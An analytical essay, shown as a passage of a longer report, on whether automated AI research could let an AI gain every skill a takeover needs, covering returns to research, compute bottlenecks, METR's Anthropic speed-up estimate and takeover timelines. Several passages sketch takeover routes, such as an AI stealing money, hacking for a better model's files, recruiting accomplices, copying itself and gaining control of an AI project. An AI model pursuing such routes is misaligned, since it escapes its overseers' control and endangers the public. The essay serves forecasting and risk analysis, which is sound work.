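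Keeping notes and changing a model's weights have different effects. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave AI systems a stream of 200 grid puzzles based on 25 rules, which recurred with new grids. Every hint and wrong answer added a penalty. The systems were then tested on 100 puzzles with new rules. Agents that only kept notes reduced their penalties on the new rules by almost nothing, including those using GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra. On the old rules, Luna reduced its penalties by 62% to 72%, but only after the researchers told it to write, check and store a program for each rule.

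Training worked better. Lenton and colleagues adjusted a small model's weights as it worked so that it imitated a stronger one. This saved 57% of the cost on old rules and 29% on new ones, and the model solved about half of the new puzzles, up from 18% before training. Part of the gain came from learning to use the software it was working in. The method also needs a stronger model to imitate, which the best AI would not have. So the only learning that carried over to new problems was a small version of what AI researchers already do when they train a model.

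The 2026 evidence that AI models can learn quickly within a task is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can retain what they learn across tasks. But the agents that did best in the tests by Asawa's group and the CLE Team used models older than Astra. Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 only weeks before GPT-6 scored nearly 100%, so the newest models might also do much better at continual learning.

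### Money, persuasion and hacking can also buy AI research

An AI could use AI research ability to gain the other skills, which makes it look special, but the reverse is also possible. An AI with money could hire researchers and rent chips. A sufficiently persuasive AI could talk human researchers into doing the work, and one good at hacking could steal money, computing time or the files of a better model. Several of Bostrom's six abilities also lead to one another in this way. If a master capability is any skill that an AI can convert into all the others, hacking may qualify too. In the invented example, hacking arrives in month 6, a year before automated AI research.

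However, the people an AI hires to do AI research will work at human speed. The arrival dates in the formula already assume that large companies are paying many talented researchers to improve AI. Those companies spend billions, so an AI that stole $100 million and spent it on more researchers would hardly change the dates. The AI might control the resulting model, though, because it would be running the project that produced it. Stolen money and recruited accomplices are therefore more useful for gaining control of an AI project than for speeding up progress.

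Supporters of the original claim can also answer that only AI research improves the skill it depends on, because it produces better AI researchers, which can then do the next round of research better. Other activities can compound too. Profits can be reinvested, recruits can recruit others, and a hacker can use captured computers to attack more computers. But these give the AI more resources without making it better at investing, recruiting or hacking. Their growth is also limited, because other investors compete for the same profits, defenders repair their networks, and there are only so many people to recruit.

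General learning ability falls somewhere in between. *Continual Learning Exam* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for lasting changes that make an AI better at making later improvements. By that standard, an AI that learned a hundred games would not have improved itself recursively unless it also became a better learner.

Feedback makes AI research special only if the feedback is strong enough. Suppose the first automated researchers build a successor 10% better than they are, that successor builds one 1% better than itself, and each later improvement is also a tenth of the one before. The total gain would level off at about 11%, and AI research would be one convertible skill among several. The section "How quickly could automated AI research raise AI capabilities?" covers the evidence on the feedback's strength.

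### Do all skills rise together?

One underlying factor may drive all of an AI's skills, in which case none of them would be a master skill. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared part of their performance the g factor. If AI has something similar, its skills in AI research, persuasion and planning would improve together without any of them causing the others to improve.

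In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a single factor behind models' benchmark scores. Its index, which combined 39 benchmarks into one number for each model at the time, predicted models' scores on the individual benchmarks very well. Epoch AI then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch AI filled gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark, from science questions to coding to mathematics, had a positive weight in it.

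The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to office work and using a computer, and negative weights to very hard mathematics and understanding video. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and the skills improve together because customers want all of them and developers can afford the work. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did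 not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though not decisive.

The first component's size probably overstates how closely skills are linked. Newer models have had more computing power and better data than older ones, so almost any two skills will correlate across a few years of releases. Filling in missing scores from similar cases also tends to strengthen correlations. None of the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists as most important to either component measures persuasion, deception or political strategy, which matter a good deal in takeover scenarios.

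Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on a closely related one. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, but on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-5.6 scored 8% and Opus 5 scored 30%. If both tests measured only one shared ability, GPT-5.6 should not have been so far behind on the second. This is just one pair of models, and by November the best models from both companies had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

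In a fully deep world, AI research ability would add little, because persuasion and planning would improve at the same time anyway. A tester could use almost any hard benchmark as a rough guide to the other skills. In a contingent world, automated AI researchers would matter much more, since they could do the separate work that each skill takes. But the master-capability claim would also be harder to satisfy there, because the automated researchers would need suitable practice data for each skill and may not be able to get it for all of them.

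Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that Bostrom never settles on one of three notions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Bostrom's argument for explosive growth relies on the single quantity, because his equations need one number that grows faster as it gets larger. But his AI gains all six abilities easily only if intelligence means the whole range of human mental skills, and nothing guarantees that this range grows as one quantity. The narrow notion of planning skill makes it plausible that a very intelligent machine could keep an absurd goal.

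The four-premise argument avoids most of this because it separates, as Chalmers does, the ability that grows from the abilities that people worry about. It is harder to answer Fodor's further point that skill at designing AI may itself consist of separate abilities that have to improve in the right balance. A reader replied beneath the essay that an AI could improve several abilities at once.

Simple mathematics supports both of them. Let x be skill at coding and experiments and y be research taste, and suppose each speeds up the growth of the other:

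dx/dt = a·y and dy/dt = b·x

Coding skill and taste then both settle into exponential growth at a rate of √(ab), although neither directly speeds up its own growth. If a and b are both 0.1 per month, growth is 10% a month. If better coding helps taste a hundred times less, so that b is 0.001, growth falls to 1% a month. If it does not help, taste stays constant and coding skill grows linearly. AI systems are already much better at writing code than at choosing projects, so in this model the pace would depend heavily on whether better code and faster experiments also improve their taste.

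## How quickly could automated AI research raise AI capabilities?

The faster automated researchers improve AI, the shorter each conversion lag in a takeover scenario becomes, and the less time people have to respond. Each improvement speeds up further research by making AI researchers better or cheaper. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

### The software feedback loop

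Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a company can get the same performance from half as many chips, or run twice as many copies of an AI on the chips it has. Let I be the research input, such as the number of people working on the problem. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × I^l

The exponent b describes how much harder ideas become to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. The exponent l describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but l is less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

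While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so I is proportional to A. Replacing I with A, and leaving out constants, gives dA/dt = A^(1−b+l). Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(l−b)

The ratio l/b is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When l is 1, for instance, A^b grows in proportion to cumulative research input, so A doubles 1/b times when that input doubles. Growth speeds up as A rises if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

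Suppose b is 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% more time. When b is 1, an r of 1.2 requires l to be 1.2, so doubling efficiency must more than double the useful research. That could happen if better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper.

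The starting speed matters too. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, would take this long with b = 1:

| r | If the first doubling takes 6 months | If the first doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 182 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 60 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 35 months | 6 months |

The debate over whether r is above 1 is about whether progress would keep accelerating, which is a separate question from how fast it would be. A loop with r = 0.7 that starts at one month per doubling would complete its first several doublings sooner than a loop with r = 1.2 that starts at six months per doubling. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers could greatly speed up progress at the outset. Even if each later doubling took longer, a takeover scenario might become feasible before progress had slowed much.

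The equation also can't hold forever. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, A would become infinite after 46 months. Real software has a maximum efficiency, so r must eventually fall below 1. The equation is useful only until then, and nobody knows when that will happen.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. The equation implies that if research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if the research workforce doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every 18 months, r would be about 1.3.

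Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this kind of reasoning to several types of software in 2024. They estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither is for large language models.

The research nonprofit Forethought has built on those estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all of AI development. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a middle value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With b at 1, each doubling would take 52% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 84% less time at the top, so the range includes both a loop that quickly stalls and one that finishes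 very soon after it starts.

The follow-up gives a probability of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates, when companies were adding chips as well as improving software. The loop would have to match that through software alone. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a similar range from interviews with AI researchers, with an estimate that the pace would rise by a factor of two to 20.

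There is good reason to doubt that a historical r would apply to a loop running on fixed chips, because in the past companies were also training ever larger models, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A design might be 1.1 times as efficient in a small training run and four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times more computing. Anyone who measures progress at the larger scale will credit the whole fourfold gain to researchers, although part of it came from the extra chips and would disappear if the number of chips were fixed.

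Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so the scale of training changes only a little between measurements. The guess could be wrong, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

Much past progress also came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published model recipe with each year's public collection of training text, from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Automated researchers could filter and rewrite text, but some of the gain came from collecting more broadly from the web, which is harder to repeat. The experiment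 used very small training runs, so it provides little evidence about algorithms that help only at scale.

### The compute bottleneck

The loop above treats research as pure labor, but AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labor and chips substitute poorly for each other, adding researchers without adding chips soon achieves little. Economists describe this with a production function, which gives output for any mix of inputs:

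research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labor, K is the chips available for experiments, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is low when the two inputs are hard to swap. An elasticity of 1 is the special case known as Cobb-Douglas, where output is L^½ × K^½. With chips fixed, extra labor multiplies research output as follows:

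| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 would stop an explosion almost immediately, because no number of AI researchers could more than double the pace of research. An elasticity of 0.83 allows a large but limited speed-up. The question is hard to settle because elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give nearly the same result for the first tenfold increase in labor. A company could therefore see its research reach about three times the old pace without learning whether the speed-up has a limit.

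In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing, using a decade of data on staff and computing at leading AI companies. Labor and chips looked like good substitutes when they counted all research computing, but labor could hardly replace chips when they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models the chips would allow. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

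Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training-data startup Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. In the same article, Davidson, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, called limited computing power "the strongest objection" to it. In their joint paper, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments as algorithms improve.

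Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how much efficiency gains increase the number of useful experiments. Suppose research output is L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labor and K is experiments, and suppose that r is 1.4 when both grow together. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If only labor grows, r falls to 1.4 × 0.55, or 0.77. If every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments, r stays at 1.4. To break even, each doubling of efficiency must raise the number of useful experiments by about 29%. The increase should be well above that if researchers can test ideas on small models. It could be close to zero if they have to test them at close to full size and the full-size model keeps using all the chips.

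*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, rates an AI by how much it speeds up research labor. A "10x AI" is as useful to a company as having its employees work ten times faster. Overall AI progress would speed up by much less, because part of it comes from adding chips and because experiments take time.

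To estimate how much faster labor speeds up overall AI progress, Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for 40% of that progress and subtracts a "tax" for the compute bottleneck. If AI triples labor speed and the tax is 25%, the gain in labor speed falls from 2 to 1.5. Software progress is then 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast. The tax rises with each further doubling of labor.

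| Level | How capable it seems | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A fairly junior engineer, but fast and very knowledgeable | About 1.6 times as fast (1.4 to 1.8) |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a top AI company | About 3.2 times as fast (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all mental work | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times as fast |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than people at virtually all mental work | Unknown |

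The ranges in the last column run from a 50% tax to no tax. Greenblatt also offers a simpler rule, the square root of the labor speed-up. For a 3x AI, the two methods give similar answers. For a 10x AI, the square root gives software progress 3.2 times as fast but overall progress only 1.9 times as fast.

### Anthropic's speed-up

In 2026, AI companies began to publish evidence on how much AI was speeding up their own research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its research and development work in August. This figure measures how the company divides up its work, which is only indirectly related to speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or smaller if people spend much of the saved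 time checking Claude's work.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and examining internal data to measure how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

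Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore a judgment that outsiders cannot check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further. However, the table of elasticities shows that a ceiling could be hard to see at this stage.

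If the doubling is real, research labor must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Software is only one source of AI progress, so for overall progress to double, software progress has to speed up by a factor of perhaps 2.5 (if software accounts for two thirds of progress) to 3 (if it accounts for half). Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If labor and experiment chips matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the labor speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the current labor speed-up is about 10 times.

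Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. If software accounts for two fifths of progress, Greenblatt's square-root rule implies that 12 times the labor makes overall progress about 2.0 times as fast, which agrees with METR. Greenblatt's guess for a 10x AI was 3.2 times. Either compute limits progress more than that guess assumed, or the employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

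The benchmark trend has other possible explanations. The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. METR's figure falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which fits this reading, although METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

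Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived, which supports the idea that these models produced a jump. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. If developers train hardest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, benchmark scores can start rising faster even when research in general has not sped up.

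Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labor and K is chips. If both grew fourfold, software progress would be four times as fast, but the growth in labor alone would speed it up by a factor of only about 2.1. Accounting for this kind of increase in chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

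Tadepalli's point matters for the feedback loop because the loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips. A company can reassign chips from other uses to research only until it has none left to reassign. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra experiments, the current pace would overstate what AI labor could achieve without them. But companies are still buying chips, so the combined speed-up from software and chips is the better guide to the next year or two.

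### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which it attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

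The finding is good evidence that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI without a measurable gain in speed, and it counts against treating the share of AI-written code as a sign of acceleration. It does not show that other companies had the same experience, because they may use AI differently and each has its own index. An index of finished models also lags behind the research that will produce the next ones. On November 29, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, quoted an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, without giving a number. His remark and the October finding are hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or the index misses it.

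In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that the best single guide to AI progress is how well a raw model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki reported the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code.

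Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

The sevenfold change in slope looks more dramatic because it follows a slow period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. Those gains came almost entirely from the later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability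 scores of 127 and 149. A sudden fall in loss therefore need not mean that overall progress has sped up by as much.

The fall in loss may also have a cause other than AI-driven research. A LessWrong user called gw proposes that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, on a large stock of chips that it had not yet used for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a fall caused by AI-driven research should continue or get steeper. Another year of data should help to tell the two explanations apart.

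The scores may also be unreliable for technical reasons. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores, and the set of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. On December 5, METR researchers proposed an explanation for why the loss broke its trend while broader capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes their hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so an improvement in the raw model may not show up in the indexes immediately.

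Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. A loss curve combines the effects of more chips, better data and better algorithms, and only part of the combined effect is the software progress that the feedback loop depends on. To estimate r, outsiders would have to know how much research labor and computing went into each improvement, and companies have published very little of that information.

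### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to help AI research a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". People still have to make many of the decisions in building a model, and organizations still have to decide who gets which chips. Models pursue measurable goals in mathematics and software at a superhuman level, but Lambert thinks they have severe limits in intuition and creativity. He expects agents to quickly find more areas where AI outperforms people, but not to fix the general limitations of language models.

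Lambert also describes automated research as a way of using more computing to find a good recipe for a model, instead of to train the model itself. Lambert thinks this helps much less than people at the leading companies believe. Being right to bet on AI early does not make their next forecast right. If it were right, Lambert says, a series of efficiency gains that build on one another should already be making models dramatically smaller and cheaper, but nobody has seen this so far.

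Human bottlenecks could greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes 90% of the work a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. If people keep 30% of the work, it goes about three times faster. However fast AI gets at its share, the speed-up can't exceed 10 times in the first case or 3.3 times in the second. The only way past these limits is to hand over the remaining work, which includes choosing what to work on, where AI models are weakest.

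The measurements at Anthropic support part of this picture. If researchers are working 10 or 12 times faster and progress has only doubled, most of the extra labor is being wasted. But a lossy loop can still be fast. In the table of doubling times, a loop with r = 0.7 that starts at one doubling a month slows at every step and still raises efficiency a thousandfold in 30 months. Lambert's argument is strongest against a scenario in which AI goes from good researcher to superintelligence in weeks. It is weaker against one that takes a couple of years, particularly if the share of work that people have to do keeps shrinking, as Anthropic's figures suggest it did in 2026.

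### From automated research to an AI that could take over

In January 2025, Greenblatt's median guess was that AI would speed up AI research labor tenfold by about January 2030, with a one-in-four chance of this happening by January 2027. Greenblatt expected AI able to do virtually all remote work a median of about a year and a half after the speedup, and AI able to take over, if nobody took precautions, a median of about two years after the speedup. Greenblatt said that colleagues at Redwood and METR held similar views.

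The two years start from a tenfold speed-up, which comes before full automation, so the gap Greenblatt expected between full automation and takeover ability was presumably shorter. Greenblatt's test for the starting point was whether credible people inside AI companies would say that AI was as good as having their employees run ten times faster. By that test, the reports of a 12-fold speed-up at Anthropic suggest that the starting point has arrived, around the early end of the forecast. Adding two years would put AI capable of a takeover in late 2028. However, the reports are informal, and the guess about the gap is almost two years old.

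The AI Futures Project's current forecast is shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast by November, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all mental work will arrive before 2028. If both milestones fall in 2027, the gap between them will be less than a year.

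The forecast rests on several methods, which give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

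The first date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The group also cites a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence about a year after the November forecast if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. This would put the superhuman researcher sometime in 2027.

These forecasts can change quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The METR report was the biggest single reason for the change, and most of its key evidence is secret. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of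 the pace predicted in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Several of the methods in the November update assume no feedback. Extending the trend in research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, even if progress never becomes faster than its recent pace. On this forecast, an r below 1 would therefore do little to delay the automation of AI research. It would mostly lengthen the time that automated researchers then need to turn their research skill into other capabilities.

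## Would better AI research produce every skill a takeover needs?

The feedback loop directly improves only skill at AI research, however fast it runs. The master-capability claim also requires automated researchers to turn that skill into persuasion, strategy, biology and any other skill a takeover requires. This is the hardest premise to defend, because companies have improved AI fastest in fields where they had plenty of examples and could easily check the answers.

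Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that better AI research would not produce every other skill, at least on the timescale people usually imagine. He accepts that companies may soon automate AI research, and thinks superintelligence is possible. But he doubts that a data center full of brilliant AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company.

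### The argument from missing practice

Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they get to practice. He sees little sign of a single general ability that lifts every skill at once. Mechanize, a training-data startup, says one engineer spends a week on each of its practice environments to fix one failure in a leading model. If coding skill spread automatically to other skills, companies would have little reason to pay for this. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also takes this spending as a sign that the companies expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

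For most skills, Reed continues, the practice data does not exist. The internet is full of writing about negotiation, management and war, but has few records of the steps people took while doing these things. Training on this writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The model learns to produce advice that sounds good rather than strategies that win. Code is the main exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself. Reed makes a partial exception for some legal, marketing and communications work, where AI companies can use their own staff's work as practice data.

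Reed doubts that the record supports the natural reply that better algorithms would learn more from less data, because much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data. The pretraining experiment described in the last section found the same. His main objection is that an algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing without examples. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor, and he thinks most skills now lack data in the same way.

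Reed gives two reasons why automated researchers could not replace the missing data with simulations. First, they would struggle to tell whether a model had improved at a task they did not yet understand. Even in coding, where tests are unusually good, he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A test of how well a model would do as president would be far worse. Second, some of the information does not exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator inside a data center would have nothing to copy. Reed, who credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, compares this to spending weeks planning for a board game and seeing the plan fail as soon as other people start to play.

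He concludes that superintelligence in most fields won't come until companies use AI throughout the economy or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, for example by running factories where workers wear cameras. Patel has written of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" for similar reasons. Herbie Bradley, whose posts Reed also draws on, warns against assuming that AI can improve inside an AI company without anything from outside.

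### Goodhart's law

Reed's title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually paraphrase this as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem as using a metric to improve a system until improving the metric further is useless or harmful.

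Suppose a test score is the sum of real skill and a knack for that particular test, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount across training methods. An automated researcher tries 1,000 methods and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, half of that method's lead over a typical method comes from real skill and half from knack. If the researcher keeps searching with the same test, and knack is easier to raise than skill, a shrinking share of each new gain will be real skill.

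AI companies guard against this by testing finished models on problems that nobody used in development. This works well in mathematics, where a new problem is as good a test as an old one, but badly for winning an election, because newly invented elections have the same faults as the first set. In a "Goodhart singularity", an isolated AI would improve rapidly on its own tests and appear to approach superintelligence, but its skills would fail outside the data center.

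### What Reed's critics can answer

Reed treats the AI as isolated until it has finished improving. But an AI that learns quickly could leave the data center without a skill and pick it up on the job, as people do. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a large and varied set of real problems to test it on. He wrote this in May 2026, and by September GPT-6 had nearly perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so some ability to learn in new settings can come from settings that people invented. But such games are a poor guide to the learning Reed has in mind, which involves other people.

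AI companies already sell their models to people in many occupations, and every conversation or task that a customer shares is a possible source of practice. If skills depend on deployment, some of that deployment will have happened before anyone automates AI research, so automated researchers would start with a growing stock of real-world data. How much this helps depends on whether customers share the data, which Reed thinks companies will have to persuade them to do, and on whether the data shows how things turned out. For example, a record of the advice a chatbot gave someone before a salary negotiation is of little use if nobody reports the resulting salary.

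Self-play is another way around missing data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It could do this because the rules of chess settle who has won. Hacking is similar, since one AI can defend a computer while another attacks it, and the computer's records show whether the attacker got in. Two copies of an AI can also negotiate with each other for millions of rounds. But this rewards skill at negotiating with similar AIs, and the tricks they learn may not work on people.

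People also manage many tasks they have never practiced. A new president, for example, relies on experience of campaigning, running organizations and making deals. So an AI might be able to do a task even without data on it, depending on how well its skills carry over from tasks that do have data.

The last reply is that Reed argues against rapid superintelligence in every field, and a takeover requires much less than that. No takeover scenario requires an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company. An AI that could hack extremely well, copy itself and pay people to do the rest might be dangerous while remaining mediocre at most jobs. The reply is weaker for takeovers through political persuasion, because Reed's examples of skills without data include negotiating with the Houthis and becoming president, which are close to what the AI would have to do.

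### Does skill carry over between fields?

Automated researchers could gain a skill through transfer, where it appears as a side effect of training on something else, or by deliberately training a model in it. The master-capability claim requires only one of these to work for each skill a takeover needs.

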